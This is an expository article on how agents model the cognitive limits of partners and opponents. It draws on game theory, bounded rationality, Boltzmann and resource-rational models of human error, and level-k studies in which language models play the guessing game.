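# Modelling the Cognitive Limits of Others in Human-AI Cooperation

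## Why coordination requires predicting others

Modelling the cognitive limits of others means predicting what a person or machine will do from what they can perceive, remember, compute and decide in the time available. Game theorists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers all study this problem because it arises wherever the result of one choice depends on someone else's. Suppose two people are carrying a table that will fit through a doorway only on its side. If both tip it to the left, or both to the right, it goes through. If they tip it in opposite directions, they jam it against the frame or drop it. Neither direction is better in itself, so each carrier has to predict which way the other will tip the table and do the same.

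People usually settle this by talking, but the carrier at the back may not be able to see the door frame, or may hear "left" and not work out in time whose left the speaker means. So the front carrier needs some idea of what the other person wants, and also of what they can see and work out before the two reach the door.

### Best responses and equilibrium

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A best response is the action or policy that does best given what the agent expects the others to do. The two carriers have a joint goal, an outcome that both want and neither can bring about alone. A modelled agent is a partner if it shares the modelling agent's goals and an opponent if their goals conflict.

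The standard notion of a stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium, comes from John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). It is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

That proof does not help the two carriers get the table through the door. One of Nash's examples has the same structure as their problem, though he attached no story to it. Two players each pick one of two options. If the picks match, each gets 1, and if they differ, each loses 10. The game has three equilibria: both left, both right, and both tossing a fair coin. Nash called it "unsolvable" in a technical sense. In a solvable game, a player's strategy from one equilibrium can be combined with the other players' strategies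 from any other, and the result is still an equilibrium. Here, if the front carrier follows "both left" and the back carrier follows "both right", they crash, even though each has done what an equilibrium prescribes.

With the same payoffs, the value of tipping either way depends on how confidently the front carrier can predict the back carrier. If the front carrier believes the back carrier will tip left with probability p, tipping left has an expected payoff of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, and tipping right has an expected payoff of 1 − 11p. Left is better than right when p is above one half, but its expected payoff is positive only when p exceeds 10/11, about 91 percent. If the carriers can also put the table down and talk, for a payoff of zero, a front carrier who is 80 percent sure should do that. Without that option, a carrier who makes no prediction can guarantee an average payoff of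 no more than −4.5, by tossing a coin.

In a two-person zero-sum game, by contrast, one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash noted that any equilibrium strategy for one player in such a game forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Either player can also secure a guaranteed value without predicting what the opponent will do, and prediction is useful for winning more than that. But the carriers in the doorway can guarantee themselves so little that they have to predict each other, or talk, to do well at all.

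A game can have many more than three equilibria. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* describes two players who must divide $100. Each independently claims a whole number of dollars and receives it if the two claims add up to $100 or less; otherwise both get nothing. There are 101 equilibria in which the claims add up to exactly $100. In real life many people would claim $50, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out. The article adds that salience alone gives a player no reason to choose an option. Claiming $50 becomes rational only if it is common knowledge that the even split is the salient one, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This requirement seems too strict, since a confident enough belief that the other player will claim $50 would be enough. Either way, the belief has to come from knowledge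 about people. In 1951 Nash remarked that empirical tests of another game, with two equilibria in pure (unrandomised) strategies, showed a tendency toward one of them, though nothing in his definition of equilibrium favours that one.

### What equilibrium reasoning asks of the players

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for two players to reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone. If each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, meaning what the other expects them to do, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. These conditions are weaker than theorists had supposed necessary, because they do not require common knowledge. They still assume that each player knows what the other expects, which the carriers do not. A front carrier who already knew what the back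 carrier expected would have little left to solve. A later survey, *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, ends by expressing dissatisfaction with justifications of this kind, partly because they assume that players start from common prior beliefs.

These conditions also require agents to be rational, which is a demanding assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a perfectly rational agent as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve what is typically a complex optimisation problem. Most formal models of decision making also assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows logically from its commitments and options. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in the 1960s that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute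 the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Choosing well takes more computation in a game, because a player who wants a best response to a rational opponent has to solve the opponent's problem too. In Nash's worked example, three players each hold one card, either high or low, and each has two chips to bet. The game has a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.31. It is hard to believe that anyone at a card table works out that number in their head. Nash thought that much more complex games might be feasible to analyse only with approximate computation.

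Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, is another route to equilibrium that needs less thought. Each player treats the record of the other's past actions as an estimate of the other's strategy and responds to that estimate. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) place fictitious play among the earliest work on modelling opponents. In some games such players settle into an equilibrium, but this takes many rounds together, and two strangers at a doorway have no past rounds to learn from.

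Assuming that players have unlimited computation makes them easier to model, which may explain some of the assumption's appeal. The modeller needs to know only the players' goals, their information and the rules of the game, and can ignore how each player thinks. If players have limits, two people with the same goal and the same information may act differently, so the modeller also needs to know how each of them thinks.

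### Simon's objection

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued against assuming unlimited computation. His 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation proposed a model of rational choice for organisms with limited computational ability, and he published the finished paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, in 1955. In it he criticized game theory, among other targets, writing that psychological limits make human efforts at rationality at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the rationality that game-theoretical models imply. By 1957 he was calling his alternative bounded rationality.

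Simon begins with what classical theories of choice require. The agent must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, under most of the classical rules, know which outcome each action brings or at least the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can do it, in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his own evidence was thin, consisting of introspection, casual observation and some rough counting. The most persuasive part is the counting, which he did for chess. In the middle of a game, eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal continuations. Simon experimented with two such positions and found that a simple search procedure cut the lines of play to fewer than 100 in each.

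The player searches less by looking for a good move instead of the best one. The player picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then checks the opponent's replies. If a reply spoils the plan, the player tries another move. The search stops at the first satisfactory option, a rule that Simon soon named satisficing. The standard for "satisfactory", which he called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He also distinguished the options open to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers. He treated limits on computation as constraints on the choice, comparable to an animal's top running speed. A cognitive limit in this sense is a bound on what an agent can perceive, remember, compute or decide in the time it has.

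Simon's examples of how people choose also show what someone predicting those choices would need to know. In one, a house seller will accept $15,000 or more and receives offers one at a time. If the first offer is $16,000, the seller takes it and never sees the $25,000 offer that might have come next. An observer who knows the seller's threshold and the order of the offers can predict the sale exactly. In another example, a chess player has two different moves that each force checkmate. The player will adopt whichever comes to mind first, and Simon conceded that nobody had a theory to predict the order in which a player examines the moves. Besides knowing that an agent is limited, a modeller therefore has to know how it searches, unless the environment fixes the order of the options, as the stream of offers does for the seller.

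### Working with strangers

In daily life, people use theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from these. The front carrier uses it when noticing that the back carrier cannot see the frame. This reasoning can be nested, as in "she thinks that I will tip left", and how many levels people use is an empirical question.

AI researchers build explicit models of other agents. Albrecht and Stone define such a model as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style of play. They consider these models a key requirement for effective collaboration when agents have no agreed protocol for communicating or coordinating. Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination both describe this situation. In ad hoc teamwork, an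 agent collaborates with teammates without any prior coordination. It cannot change how they behave and may not know their behaviour in advance, but it can learn as the work proceeds. In zero-shot coordination, an agent works with a partner it has never met or practised with, so the first attempt counts.

*Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) examines a small case in which a program assumed that its human partner had no cognitive limits. The person moved a worker across a grid toward one of two to four workstations, and the program, called the fetcher, had to bring the right tool for that workstation. The fetcher inferred the destination from the person's steps, assuming that the person always took a shortest path, so a single careless step could lead it to rule out the true destination. While several destinations remained possible, it waited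 unless some action was right for all of them.

The data came from an earlier online experiment in which 45 people played 16 layouts each and visited 399 distinct states of the grid. In 237 states, about 60 percent, they took an optimal step nearly every time. The share of optimal steps was between 0.5 and 0.9 in roughly another 30 percent of states, and close to zero in 40 states. The lowest group probably makes people look worse than they were, because most of those states had a single visitor, and the share from one visit can only be 0 or 1. These percentages also count states rather than steps, so they do not measure how often people erred.

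### The claim and its premises

The claim under examination is that an agent which models the cognitive limits of others will coordinate better with partners and compete better against opponents. It rests on three premises:

1. Agents, human and artificial, have cognitive limits that affect what they do.
2. A modeller can learn those limits, from behaviour or from other evidence.
3. A modeller who knows the limits predicts and acts better than one who does not.

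Of these, the existence of limits is the easiest to accept. Simon's chess arithmetic applies to any agent with finite computation, and people in the grid experiment departed from the optimal path even in a very simple task.

Learning the limits is harder. A step off the shortest path in the grid might reflect a limit, boredom, or an attempt to signal the destination to the fetcher, and Hanina and colleagues counted all of these alike. Albrecht and Stone point out that learning is also computationally hard if the modeller represents the other agent as a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states). Learning that automaton from behaviour is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The modelled agent may also change while the modeller is still learning.

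Chess programs traditionally used minimax search, which picks the move that does best against a flawless opponent. According to Albrecht and Stone, researchers recognised from the 1980s and 1990s that real players have biases and bounded computation, and that a program with knowledge of these could get better results than minimax. Such a program is less safe, because a move chosen for a weak opponent may lose to a strong one. The potential gain is larger with partners, because acting without prediction can be as poor as the coin toss in the doorway. The evidence from the grid does not yet show this gain, because Hanina and colleagues fitted a model of human error but had not given it to a fetcher, so they could not say whether the tool would have arrived sooner. A modeller who is right that a partner is limited but wrong about how can also end up worse off than one who assumed a flawless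 partner. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence, for both partners and opponents.

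## How a limit changes what an agent is likely to do

Suppose the two carriers have reached the doorway and the back carrier is still holding the table flat. Four different reasons could explain this, and they would look the same from the front. She may not be strong enough to tip the table, or she may not have worked out that it fits through on its side. She may believe the doorway is wider than it is because the tabletop blocks her view. Or she may be able to tip the table and know that she needs to, but not want its edge to scratch the floor.

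The front carrier needs to tell these explanations apart because they lead to different predictions about what the other carrier will do next. If she cannot tip the table, no hint will help and somebody else has to lift her end. If she has not found the solution, she may find it with more time, or at once if the front carrier says "on its side". If she is wrong about the doorway, she needs to hear how wide it is and can work out the rest. If she does not want to tip the table, she will ignore both the hint and the measurement, but a blanket on the floor may change her mind.

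Lack of strength is a physical limit, which *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) separates from cognitive limits such as the size of working memory. Failing to find a solution comes from a limit on computation. Not knowing a fact may or may not come from a limit. If the back carrier cannot see the frame from where she stands, or has forgotten its width, the cause is a limit of perception or memory. If nobody has told her the width and she had no way to check it, her ignorance does not reflect a limit that a modeller could expect to affect her again in the next room.

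An agent that fails to find an option can seem not to want it. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to the orange star when both are easy to find. In another maze, the best path to the orange star is harder to find but not longer, and the agent goes to the blue star. An observer who saw only the second walk would conclude that the agent prefers the blue star. One who saw both could infer that the agent still wants the orange star, and could help it with a hint at the start, such as "move right".

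### Delay, perception, memory and planning depth

An agent with a delay acts on a situation that has already passed. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that every mental operation takes time and that the world keeps changing while a person thinks. If the back carrier takes a second to react, she steers by where the door frame was a second ago.

A limit of perception makes different situations look alike. The human eye resolves fine detail only in a small part of the retina, so a driver watching the car ahead may behave the same way whether the pavement is empty or a child is standing on it. A limit of memory makes an agent lose information it once had. Someone who hears a ten-digit door code once and then walks down a long corridor will probably remember only part of it on reaching the door.

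Planning depth is the number of steps ahead an agent searches before it acts. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who lock themselves out because they did not think about their keys before they left.

A modeller can write each of these limits as a restriction on the agent's policy:

- With a delay of d steps, the action depends on the situation d steps ago.
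- With a limit of perception, the action probabilities are the same in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart.
- With a limit of memory, the action depends only on what the agent has retained, for example its last few observations.
- With a planning depth of d, rewards more than d steps away have no effect on the choice.

Each restriction rules out some behaviour, and this is how knowledge of a limit can improve a prediction.

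The same agent may also think further ahead at some moments than at others. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, simulate a planner that draws a random search budget whenever its current plan runs out. It explores at most that many states, then carries out the partial plan it has found. They made medium-sized budgets the most likely because they reasoned that very long plans take too much computation and very short ones are of little use. In a maze of locked doors, such a planner sometimes walks towards a gem and has to turn back for a key. It sometimes uses its only key to get closer to the gem and can then never reach it.

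### Predicting when the limit is uncertain

An observer usually does not know exactly what another agent's limit is. The prediction then has to average over the possibilities:

P(a|s) = Σ_c P(c) · P(a|s,c)

Here a is an action, s is the situation and c is a possible limit, such as a planning depth of two. P(c) is how strongly the observer believes the agent has that limit, and P(a|s,c) is the probability that an agent with that limit takes action a in situation s. Jacob and colleagues use a sum of this form where c is an inference budget, the amount of computation an agent uses to make a decision.

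Entropy measures how narrow the resulting prediction is:

H = −Σ_a P(a|s) · log₂ P(a|s)

Entropy is measured in bits. A prediction that gives one action a probability of 1 has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely actions give one bit, and four give two bits.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three routes. Route A offers a reward of 4 after one step. Route B offers 1 after one step and 10 after three. Route C offers 2 after one step and 6 after two. The agent adds up the rewards within its planning depth and takes the route with the highest total.

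| Planning depth | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 steps | 4 | 1 | 8 | C |
| 3 steps | 4 | 11 | 8 | B |

An observer who finds the three depths equally believable must give each route a probability of one third, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the observer then learns something about the agent and assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to depths 1, 2 and 3, the prediction becomes 80 percent for A, 10 percent for C and 10 percent for B, and the uncertainty falls to 0.92 bits.

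An observer who assumes perfect planning predicts B with certainty. If the probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are accurate, that observer is right one time in ten, while the observer who predicts A is right eight times in ten. So knowing about a limit narrows the prediction compared with ignorance. It may widen the prediction compared with assuming perfect planning, but it makes the prediction more accurate.

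Entropy cannot show that gain, because it depends only on the prediction and not on what the agent does. Average surprise can, where the surprise at an action is −log₂ of the probability the observer gave it. For the observer with accurate beliefs about the agent, average surprise equals the entropy, 0.92 bits. For the ignorant observer it is 1.58 bits. For the observer who is certain of B it is infinite, because nine times in ten the agent takes a route to which this observer gave zero probability. Even a more cautious believer in perfect planning, who gives B 98 percent and the other routes 1 percent each, has an average surprise of about 6 bits, much worse than the ignorant observer's.

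An agent's limits matter for predicting its choice only when they change that choice. If route A offered 12 instead of 4, planners of all three depths would take it, so the observer could predict A with certainty without knowing the depth. Prediction also depends on whether the limit is lasting. If the agent always plans to the same depth, seeing it choose A once reveals that its depth is 1, and the observer can then predict its next choice with certainty. If it draws a new depth each time, as the simulated planner in the maze of doors does, the observer still has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the next choice, however many choices it has watched.

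### Why random noise is not a limit

Most models of imperfect people do not mention limits. They assume that people tend towards the best action and sometimes miss it at random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify the Boltzmann model as the most common version in machine learning and AI alignment:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s,a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the modeller divides by the sum over all actions to get probabilities. Q(s,a) is the true value of taking action a in situation s, and β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best action.

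In the route example, the true values are 4 for A, 11 for B and 8 for C. With β = 0.5, the model assigns probabilities of 80 percent to B, 18 percent to C and 2 percent to A. The entropy is 0.83 bits, so this prediction is even narrower than that of the observer with accurate beliefs about depth, and it ranks A, the agent's usual choice, last. Changing β to another positive value does not fix the ranking, and without a negative β, the probability of A is at most one third, which occurs at β = 0. Giving A 80 percent would require a β of about −0.4, which describes an agent that tries to avoid reward.

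Jacob and colleagues attribute this failure to the formula, in which the probability of an action depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to discover. Their two mazes differ only in the difficulty of the search, so the Boltzmann model cannot explain why the agent changes its choice of star. Another test used simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. A model with a variable search depth predicted their next action correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model also inferred about the same β for all five agents, so β was not even a rough measure of search depth. However, the comparison favours the variable-depth model because the researchers had used it to generate the agents' behaviour.

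One proposed fix, from *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), replaces the constant β with a function of the situation, β(s), so that people can be less reliable where a task is hard. This seems a sensible improvement, but a nonnegative β(s) can only change how random the choice is. In the harder maze, it could bring the agent close to choosing each star half the time, but it could not make the agent head for the blue one more often than not.

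The Boltzmann model also has a theoretical defence as a model of limited agents. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a 2013 result by Ortega and Braun. If an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and can use only a fixed amount of energy, characterised by β, to find out which are good, its best policy is a Boltzmann policy. The noise therefore corresponds to one particular limit. But in this derivation, the energy a choice takes depends on how far the agent moves its probabilities from their starting point, not on how many steps away the reward is.

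Treating a limit as noise can also make an observer misjudge what someone wants. Alanqary and colleagues showed people 16 animations of an agent trying to collect one of three gems in a maze where each key opens only one door, and asked them during the animations which gem the agent wanted. In one animation, the agent locked itself out by using its key on the first of two doors between it and the red gem. As soon as that door opened, people recognised that the agent wanted the red gem, even though they could see it would never reach it. At the same moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability that the agent wanted the red gem and raised the probability that it wanted the yellow one, the only gem it could still reach without a key.

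Across all 16 animations, the predictions of a model with short-sighted planning and occasional slips correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people, better than the alternatives. When the agent only took a few false steps and then corrected itself, models with noise alone did slightly better. Random noise is a reasonable description of a slip, in which the agent knows what to do but makes the wrong movement. The researchers scripted the mistakes, so the experiment is evidence about how people interpret errors, not how often they make them.

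A limit, unlike noise, also tends to produce the same mistake again. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who could take the short route B to work but takes the longer route A four days in a row. If the observer knows that the person wants to get to the office quickly, the standard Boltzmann model still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best route as an independent error. A person who has never worked out that B is shorter will take A again.

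Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action. It starts with more weight on better policies, and each day on route A shifts weight towards policies that choose A. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, this model predicted real players far better than the standard one, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. Laidlaw and Dragan's model captures people's consistency but does not explain its cause. Habit and muscle memory would produce the same pattern as a limit on planning, so an observer who cannot tell these apart does not know whether a hint about route B would change the person's choice.

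### Deriving behaviour from limited resources

If a modeller gives up both perfect rationality and random noise, almost any behaviour becomes possible, and something has to narrow the field. One option is a list of known human biases, but the list may leave out the one that matters. Lieder and Griffiths propose instead to assume that people make good use of the limited mental resources they have. They call the method resource-rational analysis. In simplified form, it predicts that a person will use the mental strategy

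h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] )

H is the set of strategies the person's brain can execute, u is how good the result is, and E is the average over what might happen. The cost covers the time and mental effort that the strategy takes away from other uses.

Suppose that in the route example each step of looking ahead reduces the reward by k units. A planner of depth 1 takes route A and nets 4 − k. Depth 2 leads to C and nets 8 − 2k, and depth 3 leads to B and nets 11 − 3k. Planning three steps ahead is best when k is below 3, two steps when k is between 3 and 4, and one step when k is above 4. The modeller can then derive the planning depth from k instead of assuming it. No real agent could make this calculation before choosing a depth, because it would already need to know what the deeper search would find. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and suggest that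 evolution and learning have settled most such trade-offs in advance, so a person only has to follow a simple rule.

In the analysis, the researcher describes the problem the mind has to solve, posits a set of possible strategies and the time and effort each takes, derives the best strategy in the set, and compares its predictions with data. If the predictions don't match the data, the researcher revises the description of the problem or the assumed limits and repeats the analysis. The method can explain Simon's satisficing, because stopping at the first satisfactory option can be the best rule available when examining each option takes time or effort.

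A system that has to infer what people want might use resource rationality to rule out absurd explanations of their behaviour, as well as to fill in a planning depth. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. The negative β in the route example is one such explanation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues discuss this result and suggest, but do not prove, that assuming people use limited resources sensibly may exclude such explanations. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent proposals on AI safety have taken up resource rationality because AI systems have to serve people with limited cognitive abilities.

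### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

The obvious worry is that a researcher who is free to choose the limits can make any behaviour look optimal. In the route example, the researcher can set k at 5 if the person takes A, or at 3.5 if the person takes C. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), which favours this general approach, shows how easy such a fit can be. To make an agent choose a particular machine with N internal states to act for it, the modeller only has to set a suitable penalty for the number of states.

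In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, the psychologists Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that nothing constrains what may count as a constraint. Researchers cite time in one domain, memory in another and communication effort in a third, and may end up with "just-so" stories. The three would rather use a single limit everywhere, the amount of information that a mental channel can carry. In another commentary, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus call the claim that human thought is optimal within its bounds "meaningless" in the limit, because a brain's architecture constrains it to do whatever it does. They also think that less vague versions of the claim are wrong, since people often accept large, foreseeable losses out of impatience, and some die taking selfies.

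Lieder and Griffiths reply that any limit a researcher assumes should be "empirically grounded or empirically tested". They do not accept a single kind of limit, because the capacity of a channel does not measure how much computation a person can do on the information once it arrives. On the selfies, they answer that a resource-rational mind does well on average over the situations to which it is adapted, so single blunders do not refute the theory. This seems logically correct, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any particular mistake can be explained as an exception to good average performance.

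The method has nevertheless produced results that contradict its predictions. In one common experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them move left or right, earning points for correct answers under time pressure. Researchers calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn points as fast as possible. People gather more than that, so the method does not treat every behaviour as optimal.

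The reply is weaker on how to find the limits. Lieder and Griffiths concede that poor performance can come from a tight limit, a bad strategy, or both, and that behaviour alone may not show which. One of their answers is to assume that the strategy is the best possible and work back to the limit. This is a legitimate way to estimate a limit, but the estimate cannot then serve as evidence that people use their resources well. For that, a researcher would have to estimate the limit from a different task, perhaps by measuring how long people take over each further step of looking ahead and what they could have earned in that time. If k comes out at 2, resource-rational analysis predicts route B, and a person taking route A would be evidence against it.

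A partner or opponent who only wants to predict the route does not need to assume optimality. If there is independent evidence that the person plans one step ahead, the prediction is A, whether or not that is the best use of the person's mind.

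## How deeply people and language models reason about others

In the route example, an agent had to work out only its own next steps, but each of the two carriers also has to work out the other's. The front carrier may tip left because the back carrier usually does, or because the back carrier will expect the front carrier to expect left. A player's reasoning level, often written level-k, is the number k of rounds of this reasoning that the player does.

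In the doorway example, a carrier who starts from "she will tip left" chooses left after any number of rounds of reasoning, so an observer cannot tell from the carriers' choices how deeply they reason. To measure levels of reasoning, researchers need a game in which each round leads to a different choice.

### The guessing game

To measure how deeply people reason about others, economists mostly use a guessing game, also called the beauty contest after an example by John Maynard Keynes. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches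 0 as k grows. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0.

Against real people, 0 is usually a bad guess. Suppose 60 percent of a large group is at level 0 and 40 percent at level 1. The average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 33.3 = 43.3, and the target is 28.9. A level-1 guess misses the target by 4.4, a level-2 guess by 6.7, and the equilibrium guess of 0 by 28.9. In this group, each round of reasoning after the first makes a player's guess worse. A player who knew the mix and could reason through any number of rounds would guess 28.9.

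The level-k model does not allow for that last player, because it assumes that everyone believes all the others are exactly one level below. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player responds to a mix of all the lower levels. The share of the population at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average level. A level-k player has the right idea of how common the lower levels are relative to each other, but does not imagine that anyone else reasons as deeply or more deeply. This player therefore believes that the share of level h, for any h below k, is

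g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1))

and guesses

s_k = (2/3) · Σ_{h<k} g_k(h) · s_h

where s_h is what a level-h player guesses. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average level of about 1.5 fits many games. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, expects an average of 40, and guesses 26.7.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model, τ = 1.5 |
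|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The average guess in this population is 33.5, so the target is 22.3. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the deepest reasoners guess very close to the target because they know that few people reason as deeply as they do. In the level-k model, their guesses fall below the target, towards 0.

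*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the cognitive hierarchy and level-k models by multiplying each f(h) by v^(k−h), where v lies between 0 and 1. Setting v = 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy model. As v approaches 0, the level just below the player's own outweighs all the others, which gives the level-k model. At v = 0.5, a level-2 player guesses 25.

An observer therefore cannot infer a person's level from their guess without assuming a model. A guess of 24 corresponds to level 3 in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, but falls between levels 1 and 2 in the level-k model.

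### What people guess

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments with people. In Rosemarie Nagel's first study, from 1995, students guessed 36.7 on average. None guessed 0, and only 6 percent guessed below 10. Their guesses moved closer to 0 in later rounds, after they had heard the earlier results. In a later study with groups of 18, first-year economics students averaged 29.3, and people attending game theory conferences averaged 19.0.

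People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability usually guess lower in the guessing game, but a person's level of reasoning is not a fixed trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber compared two families of games in 2015 and found that strategic sophistication varied between them. A level measured in the guessing game may therefore not predict how someone reasons in a negotiation.

### Language models in the guessing game

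Alekseenko and colleagues had five language models play the same game under the conditions of 16 earlier experiments with people. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released between May 2024 and mid-2025. Each prompt gave the rules and described the opponents, for example as students or as people feeling angry. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, with no feedback between answers.

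The table shows the average guesses in three of the experiments, all with 18 players. The target is two thirds of what people guessed in the original experiment.

| Opponents | People's average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
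| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

HSE University's press release *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* claims that the models often play "too smart" and lose. This fits Llama 4 Maverick, which guessed below the target every time. But Alekseenko and colleagues compared the models' guesses with people's average guess, and the winning guess is well below that average. Four of the five models guessed above the target when they faced first-year economics students, which means they underestimated the students' reasoning. The two GPT models came within 3 points of the target against students from various faculties.

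All five models guessed lower against opponents described as more sophisticated. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.4 against people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer, and 24.9 against people with low scores. The prompt also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the experiment cannot show whether the higher guess came from modelling the opponents' limits or from playing the part of a weak reasoner.

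Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found much shallower reasoning. Lu's agents played at levels between 0 and 1, lower than people in earlier experiments. Over repeated games, they moved towards the equilibrium in a similar way to people.

Part of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the models they used. Lu's reference list has several web pages retrieved in January 2024, so the agents were probably built on older models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, prompted in February 2024, both guessed 50. Model size also matters: with identical prompts about students of various faculties, Alekseenko and colleagues got an average guess of 42.5 from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training)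 and 17.7 from one with 405 billion.

The opponents also differed. Lu's agents played against other language-model agents, and a level-1 guess is the right response if those agents guess around 50. Alekseenko and colleagues described human opponents and asked for a single guess.

The wording of a prompt also affects how deeply a model appears to reason. When Alekseenko and colleagues replaced words in their prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against the same students rose from 22.2 to 33.5. In the level-k model, that is a drop from level 2 to level 1, even though the game was the same. The order of the five models mostly held across wordings, but a statement such as "this model reasons at level 2" means little without the exact prompt.

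### Does a language model have a fixed level?

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a language model recalls a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and then keeps to it. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models from September 2024, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower up to the 14-billion-parameter model, but the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 almost every time.

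If level 0 is a guess of 50, a guess of 44.4 is below level 1. But 44.4 is also 100 × 2/3 × 2/3. Even if everyone guesses 100, the target is only 66.7, so no higher guess makes sense. If everyone knows this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either. The largest model may have reasoned for two rounds starting from 100 instead of 50. Teo does not suggest this explanation, but it shows how much a measured level depends on what the researcher assumes about level 0.

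The claim that the level stays fixed rests on another game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens in every one of ten rounds. A token put into a common pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, so each player earns most by contributing nothing. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually contribute less. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Average contributions rose slightly for language models of every size. The largest model almost always kept contributing in the last round, even when the prompt said it was the last.

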